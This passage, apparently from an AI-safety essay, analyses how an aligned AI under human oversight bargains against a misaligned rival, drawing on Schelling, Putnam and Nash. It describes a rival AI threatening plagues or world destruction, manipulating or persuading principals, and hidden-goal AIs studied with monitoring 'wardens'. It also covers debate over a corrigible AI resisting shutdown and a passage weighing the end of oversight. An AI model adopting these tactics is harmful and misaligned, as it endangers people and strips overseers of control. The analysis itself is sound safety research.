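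Raising the offer may also fail, because principals have more reason to cancel a large promise than a small one. Suppose the probability of delivery falls by one percentage point for every site promised. A promise of 30 sites is then worth 21, as before, but a promise of 43 is worth only 24.5. The most valuable promise, 50 sites, is worth 25 because the principals would honour it half the time. If the rival insists on an expected 30 sites, no promise is enough, and the deal fails even though both sides wanted it.

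Schelling's remedy was to split a large promise into small ones. If the AI hands over one site each time the rival vacates one, neither side risks more than one site at a time. The discount then applies only to the part of the promise not yet carried out. This doesn't help with concessions that a party can make only all at once, such as revealing a secret.

Diplomats also make promises that others can overrule. Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with the people at home who must ratify the result. He distinguished voluntary defection, where a leader breaks a promise out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, where the leader can't keep it because those at home refuse. An aligned AI whose principals cancel its promise has defected involuntarily. The rival may find it hard to tell whether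 a defection was voluntary, and principals could blame someone else for a cancellation they wanted.

American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. In the mid-1980s, German officials held back from coordinating economic policy with the United States partly because they feared that the Reagan administration couldn't deliver the budget cuts it might promise.

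After the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany and Japan relied on a promise from President Carter to free American oil prices, even though Congress could obstruct him. They enacted their parts of the economic agreement more than six months before he carried out his. The agreement had no safeguards against cheating, and once they had acted, he had a strong incentive to back out. Yet Putnam found that almost nobody in the administration dismissed the promise as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage.

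### How a veto can raise the AI's share

The same dependence on people at home can help a negotiator before a deal is complete. Putnam calls the set of agreements that constituents would ratify the win-set. A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that she would like to accept an offer but could never get it ratified. Schelling gave the examples of a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, and of American diplomats who negotiate within limits set by law while Congress is out of session.

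Suppose the aligned AI works for an alliance of nine governments that must approve any deal. A fight is again worth 30 to each side, so without a ratification limit the two sides would split the 100 units evenly. The governments differ in the lowest share they would vote for, and the number of votes required determines which government's minimum the deal must meet.

| Votes required | Lowest share that passes | Outcome |
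|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 45 | 50:50, since the limit has no effect |
| 7 of 9 | 60 | 60 for the alliance, 40 for the rival |
| 9 of 9 | 75 | No deal, and a fight worth 30 to each |

When seven votes are required, the principals reject anything below 60. The rival accepts the remaining 40 units because a fight would leave it with 30. The alliance gains 10 units over an even split, and could gain up to 20 this way, because the rival prefers any share above 30 to a fight. If the vote must be unanimous, the alliance demands 75. That leaves the rival 25, so it fights and both sides lose. Putnam described the same sequence, in which a stricter ratification rule first improves a side's terms and then produces deadlock.

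A fight is worth only 30 units, so some of the principals might accept 55, and a rival that knew this would ignore the limit. But the seventh vote may belong to a government that would lose little in a fight. Putnam's rule is that constituents ratify fewer agreements when they would lose less from a failure to agree. So the alliance benefits from its least worried members if the voting rules let them block a deal. If every government would suffer badly from a breakdown, a demand for 60 is hard to believe.

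A slow approval procedure is a disadvantage while the principals' terms are still open, but it makes those terms more credible once they are fixed. In the earlier result, the AI got less when its principals needed nine hours to reply because it had to seek approval for each new counteroffer, so every refusal meant another long wait. Schelling's board, by contrast, settled its terms beforehand and then became unavailable.

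Schelling also discussed delegating to an agent with incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit over an accident more credibly than a car owner can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Principals could similarly send an AI that cares more about holding out than they do. But if they can retrain it overnight, the rival will respond to their preferences rather than the AI's. This kind of delegation therefore works only if the AI is slow or difficult to correct, which makes it less corrigible. A ratification rule avoids this drawback because the humans' voting procedure makes concessions difficult, while the AI remains fully correctable.

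### When the veto backfires

A ratification limit helps only if the rival believes in it. Suppose a deadline leaves time for one last offer, and the principals really will reject anything below 60. The rival thinks that, with probability q, they are bluffing and would accept 50. If it concedes 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 50, it keeps 50 when they are bluffing and gets 30 from a fight when they aren't, for an average of 50q + 30(1 − q). This exceeds 40 whenever q is more than one half. A rival that thinks a bluff is more likely than not therefore offers an even split, and the resulting fight leaves the alliance 30 units worse off, and the rival 10 units worse off, than a 60–40 split would have.

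The rival may also try to get the limit changed. In the example of the house, the seller can offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. Schelling concluded that a commitment of this kind mostly shifts the negotiation to a third person, who must be harder to reach or have less reason to give way. Unlike a parliament in recess, principals who can hold a vote overnight do not meet this condition.

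Sometimes no agreement satisfies both sides' ratifiers. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that failed in one capital or the other for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that no agreement could pass in both capitals. The risk grows when several groups each set a limit on the issue they care about most. When the United States prepared for talks on the law of the sea, the Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If every such group gets its way on its own issue, other countries are almost certain to reject the package.

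The rival can use the tactic too. If it binds itself to 60 units before it learns that the alliance has done the same, the two demands add up to 120. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each of whom could sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrived. Fast communication between AIs would make this accident less likely, unless one of them refused to receive messages so that it could commit first.

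### Evidence from human politics

The clearest case of a negotiator using a ratification limit comes from the Panama Canal treaty negotiations of the 1970s. The American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the text. Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. Putnam's account shows that American officials used the argument, but it doesn't measure how much they gained. He notes that public controversy over the canal seems to have reduced both sides' room to negotiate.

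Meunier and her co-authors made a stronger claim about trade talks between the European Union and the United States. They attributed the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. They call the underlying idea the Schelling conjecture. The EU's situation is closer to that of an alliance that oversees one AI, but historical cases make it hard to separate the effect of internal rules from the EU's other sources of influence.

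Public opinion can also discourage principals from abandoning a commitment. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the punishment leaders suffer at home when they fail to do what they publicly said they would. James Fearon, who developed the theory in the 1990s, argued that a public threat is more believable because backing down would bring this punishment, and an irresolute leader would be less willing to risk it. The same reasoning applies to promises. If a government has publicly backed its AI's agreement, voters may punish it for cancelling.

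Later tests support the theory with qualifications. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which the American public punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats, but not vague ones. It also cites Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding that countries with a defence pact with a nuclear power were less often the target of violent military disputes. Audience costs may explain only part of that finding, because a pact also brings military help. Leaders may also escape punishment if they can point to new information that justifies a change of course.

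An audience has to know about a commitment before it can punish anyone for breaking it. Schelling pointed out that the opening position and the final result must both be public. Two AIs might reach an agreement in minutes, in a form that no voter ever reads, and their principals could then cancel it without much loss. Schelling also expected a party with no public of its own to try to keep the other side's public out of the talks, and a misaligned rival would have that incentive.

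### Threats that no human can call off

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing human control makes a threat more credible. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a version in which President Putin's warning was ambiguous. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

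In the first experiment, with 800 citizens in September 2023, respondents put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the system was automatic than when Putin kept control. They were also more willing to give way, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 11% when Putin kept control. Schwartz and Horowitz had described the automatic system in strong terms, stating outright that a computer would make the final decision. They dropped this sentence in a second experiment with about 1,060 citizens. Respondents still found the automatic threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to give way was no longer statistically significant.

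The third experiment is the most informative about policymakers. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They put the chance of a launch at nearly the same level whether Putin decided (38.5%) or the machine did (39.1%), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can reason with. The members may also have thought that backing down from an automatic threat would be easier to explain to voters.

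Threatening in this way has drawbacks. Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit nuclear threats made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending. The public, but not members of Parliament, also thought an accidental launch was more likely under the automatic system. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not a reason to build such a system. The best-known historical example, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, did not fully remove humans. Once switched on, it checked for nuclear explosions and for a working link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

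An aligned AI under human oversight resembles the version of these experiments in which Putin decides, and the misaligned rival resembles the automatic version. The results suggest that the rival would have an advantage in making threats, though a modest one against experienced decision-makers. But the respondents were humans answering questions about an imaginary crisis, and a trusted source told them that the automatic system was real and running. An AI that faced a rival's announcement would have to find out for itself whether the announcement was true.

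In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, so Payne could see how often the two matched. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had high credibility, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Newer models may behave differently, and a game in which every contest produced a winner may reward escalation more than talks over a divisible prize would. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that an AI gains by making its threats more believable.

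### Approval before the deal and override after it

The timing of human control matters more than the amount. If humans can veto a deal before it is made, the AI can refuse low offers convincingly, but if they can cancel it afterwards, the AI's promises are less credible.

A veto and an easy override can also work against each other. Suppose the alliance's voting rule has secured a split of 60 to 40. The rival receives 10 of its 40 units immediately, and the aligned AI must deliver the other 30 next year. If the rival expects delivery with probability 0.7, the deal is worth 10 + 21 = 31 units to it, just above the 30 it could get from a fight. If an easy override lowers that probability to 0.6, the deal is worth only 28, and the rival prefers to fight. The AI can't offer the rival more, because its principals will reject anything below 60.

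The power to cancel helps in one situation, when a rival tries to extort a promise from the AI. Schelling noted that people who can't make binding promises are harder to extort. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted. Similarly, a rival gains little by forcing the aligned AI to promise 30 sites next year if the principals will cancel the promise once the danger has passed. This doesn't protect the principals from a demand that the AI hand over the sites at once.

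A corrigible AI can make agreements that are hard to cancel, because an agreement can bind its principals. A government that dismisses its ambassador still has to honour the treaty the ambassador signed. Principals could likewise replace the AI that negotiated a deal and have its successor deliver the 30 sites. Schelling observed that a corporation can borrow money because its creditors can sue it if it breaks its promise to repay. Legal arrangements that make cancellation slow and visible could similarly help the AI's principals make credible promises.

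This separation fails when the promise is about the AI itself. If the aligned AI agrees to give some weight to the rival's goals in everything it does from now on, the principals can break the agreement by retraining it. Binding the principals also stops them from cancelling a deal that their AI misunderstood or was deceived into accepting, so they have more reason to examine a deal carefully before it takes effect.

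### Whether the rival's commitments are more credible

A misaligned rival has no overseer who can cancel its promises, so it can't defect involuntarily in Putnam's sense, but it can still defect voluntarily. It has no voters to punish it, and nobody can sue it unless some authority can seize its assets. If it promises to leave 30 sites to humans next year, its reason to keep the promise is whatever it would lose by breaking it. That might be very little if it expects to be much stronger by then. The aligned AI should therefore discount the rival's promises, just as the rival discounts the principals' promises. If it thinks the rival is only 50% likely to deliver the 30 sites, it should value the promise at 15 sites.

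The rival may also be able to change its own goals or code so that it will carry out a commitment, but it could undo the change later. To be convincing, it would have to let the aligned AI inspect how it works and show that no other copy or successor could reverse the decision. It might not want to reveal that much, and the aligned AI might not be able to rule out that the evidence was faked.

The rival can make a threat more credible than a promise by building a device that carries out the threat and then giving up control of it. The aligned AI only has to verify that the device exists and works, which is usually easier than predicting the rival's behaviour over years. A corrigible AI can't commit itself this way. The rival's advantage in making commitments is therefore clearest for threats and doubtful for promises. A deal that depends on what both sides do later could fail because neither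 trusts the other, even if the aligned AI's principals intend to honour it.

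## How a rival can apply pressure through the AI's human principals

A rival can put pressure on the people an aligned AI answers to instead of outbargaining the AI itself. The rival's goal is stored in software that it can copy to many machines, and the goal lasts as long as one copy does. An aligned AI's goal depends partly on what its principals want, and they are a small number of people who can die, change their minds or make mistakes, so the AI has to protect them as well as itself.

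### Endangering people

Christiano illustrates human fragility with an AI whose only goal is paperclips and which threatens to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. The aligned AI can't make the same threats back, because a plague doesn't harm software.

The danger affects the split even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the fight that is worth 30 units to each side would also poison farmland, which the principals count as a loss of 20 units. Their fallback drops to 10, and the Nash formula gives the aligned AI (100 + 10 − 30) / 2 = 40 units instead of 50. The next section discusses whether the principals should give in to a rival that creates such a danger on purpose.

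Christiano also points out that an AI needs complex infrastructure, such as power stations and chip factories, which may be a larger or smaller liability than the human need for ecosystems. If the aligned AI could make a fight 20 units worse for the rival as well, the split would return to 50:50. But the aligned AI runs on the same kind of machinery, so its side has both liabilities. Humans have an advantage only in the extreme case where a war destroys every data centre. The rival's goal would then disappear with its last copy, while human values would survive for as long as people did.

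As an extreme protection, Christiano thinks people could be put in cold storage and revived later by their AI, though he considers this almost certainly unnecessary. He expects most people would hate it, and the AI would have nobody to ask for instructions in the meantime.

### How a peaceful deal can leave humans worse off

How much humans lose through their fragility depends on the other side's bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humanity and an AI, with no aligned AI representing the humans. Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees humans only what they would get if the talks failed, which may be less than they had before the AI existed. This is an objection to the hope that humans and AI will both benefit because they will need each other, like two species in a mutualism.

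In the model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−s·x), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises s, and at s = 3 humans need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

If the talks fail, humans lose a fraction δ of their old payoff, which Mohseni calls the human cost of conflict. The AI may also lose, because it produces less if humans don't get the minimum share that sustains their labour and infrastructure. The AI has bargaining power p, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed.

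Theorem 2 concerns an AI that doesn't care about humans but still finds it worthwhile to give them the minimum share. As p approaches 1, the human payoff approaches the larger of the payoffs from failed talks and from the minimum share. An AI with this much power gives humans only enough to keep them working and to stop them from leaving the talks. Humans end up worse off than before AI if conflict would lower their payoff at all and the minimum share is too small to restore their old payoff.

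The results below apply the theorem to the values in one of Mohseni's examples, s = 3 and a minimum share of 5%. They assume that the AI needs humans enough to agree to these shares.

| Human cost of conflict (δ) | Human payoff, compared with before AI | Human share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 5% |

Conflict can leave humans much worse off even if the AI never attacks anyone. An AI that outbids humans for land, energy and materials leaves them with less if there is no deal. Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans, δ would be zero and humans would keep their old payoff.

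Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters to see how often bargaining power determines whether both sides benefit. In 62% of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, even though the AI didn't care about humans. The deal the model predicted did so in only 37%, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.

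In the model, humans could also gain from the fragility of machines. Once an AI no longer needs humans at all, it has a reason to leave them better off than before only if they could otherwise destroy a large enough share of its potential output. At s = 3, that share is more than a third. Mohseni assumes that destroying a given share becomes harder as AI becomes more capable, because the same damage is then a smaller share of what the AI can produce.

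An aligned AI of equal power would spare humans much of this loss. In the poisoned farmland example, the principals would still get 40 units, whereas a rival with all the bargaining power would leave them with their fallback of 10. But p includes speed and commitment, so an aligned AI that waits nine hours for approval and can't bind itself may be closer to Mohseni's case than its capabilities suggest.

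### Changing what the principals want

A rival doesn't need to endanger the principals if it can change what they ask for. Christiano thinks persuasion is easier to defend against than physical danger, because people can refuse to talk to anyone except in tightly controlled settings. He thinks persuasion might still be the worse problem, because people would lose much more by cutting off contact with other humans than by physically isolating themselves from a threat.

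The rival may need to persuade only one principal. If the alliance of nine governments needs seven votes to accept a deal, and six members would already settle for 52 units, persuading a seventh lowers the alliance's demand from 60 to 52 and gains the rival 8 units. The rival could also convince the principals that their AI has gone wrong and that they should shut it down during the talks. A corrigible AI could argue against the shutdown, but it would have to comply, and it couldn't manipulate the principals into changing their minds.

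In written conversation, AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again.

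Prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts gave the human persuaders good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table compares each group's effect with the effect of a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
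|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

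The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

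When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would matter a great deal in an election campaign, but it may not help a principal who approves a deal on the day of the conversation, because the deal may already be binding when the effect wears off.

These experiments don't show how easily a rival could persuade an overseer who has AI help. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake and no adviser. A principal would know that the rival had its own interests, and could ask the aligned AI to check the rival's claims. No persuader had to compete with an opposing AI, so we can't tell what would happen if the aligned AI could answer the rival. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among relatively well-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less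 informed ones (7.0 points).

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI could help people resist manipulation. Their 120 participants each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after discussing them with an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a fund with high fees. Some participants also had a "warden", a less capable AI that read the conversation and privately warned them about manipulation. When the AI had a hidden goal, participants made the decision that served it in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some would probably have made the same choice anyway, so not all of these cases show successful manipulation.

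The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as possible manipulation. Principals with a similarly suspicious adviser might reject a good offer from the rival and end up in a fight both sides wanted to avoid.

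A more capable warden may not solve the problem. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models replaced the participants. The manipulating AI succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. The simulations are weaker evidence than the human study, because no single model predicted people's decisions well. The results of both suggest that AI help protects people considerably but not completely. Nobody has tested this help with trained officials, or against a rival that can keep trying for months.

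### Profiting from the principals' mistakes

Principals can also weaken their side through their own mistakes. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that human users make all kinds of errors an ideal strategist wouldn't. If a corrigible AI respects those errors, he argued, it will do much worse than an AI that understands what people really want and pursues it with superhuman skill. The problem is greater if unaligned AIs are there to exploit the errors.

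One error is failing to understand a good strategy. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player may see that the opponent keeps getting better positions, but can keep up only by handing every decision to an AI that plays to win.

Dai also described how a rival could exploit such a limitation in negotiations. The rival looks for a claim that the aligned AI can't check with its principals and that, if true, would make the rival likely to win a war. It adopts the claim as a belief, waits for the aligned AI to copy it, and then proposes a deal. Suppose the claim implies that the rival would certainly win, and both AIs come to believe it with 80% confidence. Both then put the rival's chance of winning at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Of the 60 units that survive a fight, the rival can expect 54 and the aligned AI 6. The Nash formula now gives the aligned AI only 26 units,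 even if the claim is false.

Christiano wasn't sure he understood this example. He replied that an aligned AI would use the same procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than literally copy the strategy. Such an AI would presumably adopt the claim only if it had a good reason to believe it.

Christiano's main answer was that a corrigible AI needn't follow its user's naive ideas about strategy. If a user has heard that car companies are profitable, the AI doesn't have to start one. It can act on the user's broader wish to make money and keep control of it, or on a still broader wish for influence to use later. He says corrigibility concerns "preferences on reflection", by which he means roughly what people actually prefer rather than what they would say if asked now. A user who expects a rival's resources to be more useful would want the AI to gather similar resources, even if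 the user couldn't identify them.

Dai was not convinced. In earlier essays, Christiano had described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences when he argued corrigible AI was safe, and on much broader ones when he argued it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only a step in training and that the AI people actually used would draw on far greater abilities, but he admitted using one of his terms inconsistently.

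### Whether principals could still correct the AI

In Christiano's reply, a corrigible AI is more competitive because it can interpret what its principals want, but this could also make it harder to correct. Under the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, a corrigible AI at least tolerates attempts to turn it off. A participant in the discussion pointed out that Christiano's version might resist its user's attempt to shut it down if it concluded that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running.

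Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that wasn't corrigible. He expected a well-calibrated AI that reached this conclusion to be right on average, but added that developers might still want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution.

That precaution seems necessary because an AI that has misunderstood its principals may also misjudge whether they would want to correct it. They can count on being able to correct it only if the shutdown works regardless of the AI's judgement, which means they can also stop it by mistake. Christiano's reply answers Dai's point about strategy, since principals don't need to understand a plan to benefit from it, but it doesn't remove the harm from mistaken overrides.

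That loss depends on how often the principals override the AI when they shouldn't. Suppose the AI normally secures 50 units, but with probability m it has misunderstood its principals and is about to sign a deal that is worth nothing to them. If they override it, they get 30 units, either from a fight or from a worse deal that the rival has talked them into. If they stop every bad deal and a tenth of the good ones, the power to override gains them 30m units on average and loses them 0.1 × 20 × (1 − m), so it is worth having if m is above about 6%. If the rival persuades them to override three tenths of the good deals, m has to be above about 17%. The calculation leaves out irreversible disasters, which would strengthen the case for keeping the override.

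Principals also can't assume that an imperfectly aligned AI would accept correction voluntarily. In a further theorem, Mohseni considers an AI with strong bargaining power that gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to a goal of its own. For humans to end up better off than before AI and still able to correct it, the weight on their welfare must be at least

ρg / (ρg + c),

where ρ is how likely humans are to use their control to correct the AI, g is how much of its own goal it achieves under the deal, and c is how much humans value control. With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the required weight rises from 0.17 when ρ is 0.1 to 0.64 when ρ is 0.9. The exact numbers depend on how the model measures each side's welfare, but the direction doesn't. The more effective correction is, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept it.

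### Costs of deference and costs of caring

Ending human oversight wouldn't remove all of these weaknesses. An autonomous AI that cares about people but takes no instructions from them would still want to prevent a plague or a famine, so a rival could still get better terms by endangering people. If it cared about the poisoned farmland as much as the principals do, it would get the same 40 units as an AI under oversight. This loss comes from caring about humans. Elara-3's small share in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which came from its aversion to war, seems to have largely the same cause.

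Persuasion and human error weaken an AI's bargaining position mainly when the AI defers to humans. A rival gains little by talking a government into lower demands if the AI doesn't take orders from that government. However, even without taking orders from people, an AI that cares about them will probably give some weight to their wishes, including foolish ones and ones that a rival has encouraged.

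Deference also makes the safety of a few people much more important in negotiations. If a rival killed the nine leaders who could approve a deal, an autonomous benevolent AI would lose nine of the billions of people it cares about, but it could go on negotiating. An AI under oversight might have nobody left to approve its next offer. Rules of succession, which many governments already have, would reduce this risk. Giving up oversight would eliminate it, but the AI's concern for people would still put it at a disadvantage in bargaining, and its principals could no longer correct it if it turned out to be less benevolent than they had thought.

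## What an AI loses by refusing to threaten or to gamble with disaster

In the poisoned farmland example, the damage was a side effect of a fight. A rival could also plan such damage to get a better deal. John Nash's 1950 theory took the disagreement point as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can influence that point by making threats.

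### Nash's variable-threat game

The extended model has two stages:

1. Each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and binds itself to do it.
2. Each side learns the other's choice, and they bargain. Their disagreement point is what they would get if both carried out their plans.

Party 1's share is still (100 + d1 − d2) / 2, so in the first stage only the difference between the two fallbacks matters. A party improves its share with a plan that would take 10 units from itself and 40 from the other side, but a plan that would take 40 from both leaves the shares unchanged.

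Suppose neither AI gets any of the 100 units without a deal, so both fallbacks start at zero. Each AI could also wreck things the other side already owns, in which case the victim would lose 40 units and the attacker 10.

| Who threatens | Aligned AI's fallback | Rival's fallback | Split (aligned AI : rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50:50 |
| Only the rival | −40 | −10 | 35:65 |
| Only the aligned AI | −10 | −40 | 65:35 |
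| Both | −50 | −50 | 50:50 |

Each side gains 15 units by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, the split is even again, but each would now lose 50 units if the talks failed, instead of nothing.

In Nash's solution the talks never fail, so this extra danger does the AI no harm. In practice it could outweigh the gain. If the talks fail 5% of the time when only the rival has made a threat, the aligned AI gets 0.95 × 35 − 0.05 × 40, or about 31 units on average. A counterthreat would raise its share to 50, but the AI would do better without one if the counterthreat raised the risk of failure above about 19%.

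The 15 units also depend on the rival being bound to carry out its threat. Once the talks have failed, the rival loses 10 units and gains nothing by wrecking the other side's property. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) lists three ways to choose a disagreement point. They lead to very different results when only the rival can do the damage.

| How to choose the disagreement point | Fallbacks (aligned AI, rival) | Aligned AI's share |
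|---|---|---|
| What each side would do if nothing bound it (an equilibrium) | 0, 0 | 50 |
| What each side has bound itself to do (Nash's threats) | −40, −10 | 35 |
| The least that each side can guarantee itself against an opponent that does its worst | −40, 0 | 30 |

Economists have tested how much Nash's 1953 result depends on binding threats. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, rebuilt the model as a series of alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, and also analysed a version without commitment. Their results matched the standard ones only when they added assumptions that the standard analysis had left implicit. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthened the case for Nash's solution. They also found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties deal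 with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. Two AIs that expect to share a solar system for a long time may be closer to that case than to a single encounter.

A corrigible AI can't commit itself to a threat by building a device that carries it out, as a rival can, so an aligned AI might end up with 35 units even if its ethics allowed threats. In that case, the AI loses nothing by refusing to threaten that it hasn't already lost by being corrigible, and adding the two losses would count the same 15 units twice.

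### A threat to destroy everything

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* gives a much more extreme example of value-sensitive bargaining, in which a minority with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. Without the threat, each side's fallback is what it already holds, so the majority keeps 99 of 100 units. If the minority can destroy everything, both fallbacks are zero and the Nash formula gives each side 50, so the minority gains 49 units by risking one.

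The majority can't benefit from copying this strategy, because a threat of total destruction favors whichever side has less to lose. If the majority announced that it would destroy the world unless it kept its 99 units, both fallbacks would again be zero and the formula would again give it 50. It would be risking 99 units of its own to threaten one of the minority's.

If two AIs hold 50 units each and only resources count, the same threat gains nothing, because both fallbacks drop from 50 to zero and the difference between them stays the same. But the principals would also lose their lives, which the rival doesn't value. If they count that as a further loss of 40 units, their fallback is −40 and their share drops to 30. Most people would put the loss far higher, which would reduce their share further. Endangering principals is effective in general because of this same weakness.

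The threat also becomes more attractive to a rival as the rival does worse. A rival that has shrunk to 10 units could use it to get back to 50. So an aligned AI that is winning, whether through better engineering or more allies, can't assume it is safe from the threat.

### Gambling with disaster

Recklessness is a separate item on Christiano's list, and it works without any threat. Suppose an aligned AI and a rival are filling 100 orbital sites with power stations, and each would fill 50 if both tested their designs properly. By skipping the tests, the rival could fill 70 before the aligned AI got to them, but with a 10% risk of a chain of collisions that would destroy every station and kill many people on the ground. The rival doesn't care about the people, so the gamble is worth an expected 0.9 × 70 = 63 sites to it.

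The aligned AI could take the same gamble and win the same sites. But if its principals count the deaths as a loss of 200 sites, the gamble is worth 63 − 20 = 43 to them, and they prefer the 50 they would get by testing. The rival would skip the tests if the risk of disaster was below about 29%, while the principals would skip them only if it was below about 7%. Recklessness is an advantage only between those two limits, because both sides would take a safer gamble and neither would take a more dangerous one.

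The aligned AI can also lose from a gamble that it has declined but its rival may take. If the rival goes ahead, the aligned AI gets 30 sites nine times in ten and shares in the disaster otherwise, for an expected value of 27 − 20 = 7. With fallbacks of 7 and 63, the Nash formula gives it 22 sites in a deal under which the rival agrees to test its designs. Its loss is much larger than the 15 units in the example of the wrecked property.

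The rival doesn't need to make a commitment here, because it would skip the tests even if nobody were watching. Christiano still doubts that recklessness matters much overall. One reason to agree with him is that many disasters would also ruin the rival's plans. A rival that planned over millions of years might test its designs carefully, since a decade's delay would matter very little to it.

### A policy of never conceding

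The main response to threats is to refuse to give in, and to make sure everyone knows this beforehand. In the example of the wrecked property, the rival gets 50 units if it makes no threat. If it makes one, it gets 65 when the aligned AI concedes, but loses 10 when the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat. The rival therefore expects to gain from threatening only if it thinks the AI is more than 80% likely to concede. This threshold is much lower for parties with less to lose.

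| Who makes the threat | Units without a threat | Units if the threat works | Units if it fails | Chance of a concession needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equal rival that can wreck property | 50 | 65 | −10 | 80% |
| A rival with 10 units that can destroy everything | 10 | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| A minority with 1 unit that can destroy everything | 1 | 50 | 0 | 2% |

An equal rival would decide against making a threat even if it thought the policy of refusal had a 50% chance of collapsing. The 1% minority would make the threat unless it was more than 98% sure that the majority would hold out. The policy is therefore least reliable against the threats with the worst consequences.

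The policy ends in disaster if the rival makes its threat anyway. The rival may have built its device before it heard of the policy, or may think that the principals are bluffing. It may also have adopted its own policy of carrying out threats whatever the other side has announced. If both sides commit before learning of each other's policies, neither can back down.

Principals do better by never giving in to the equal rival than by always giving in, as long as the rival threatens them despite this policy in fewer than one case in six. Always giving in gets them 35 units, while never giving in gets them 50 when there is no threat and loses them 40 when there is one.

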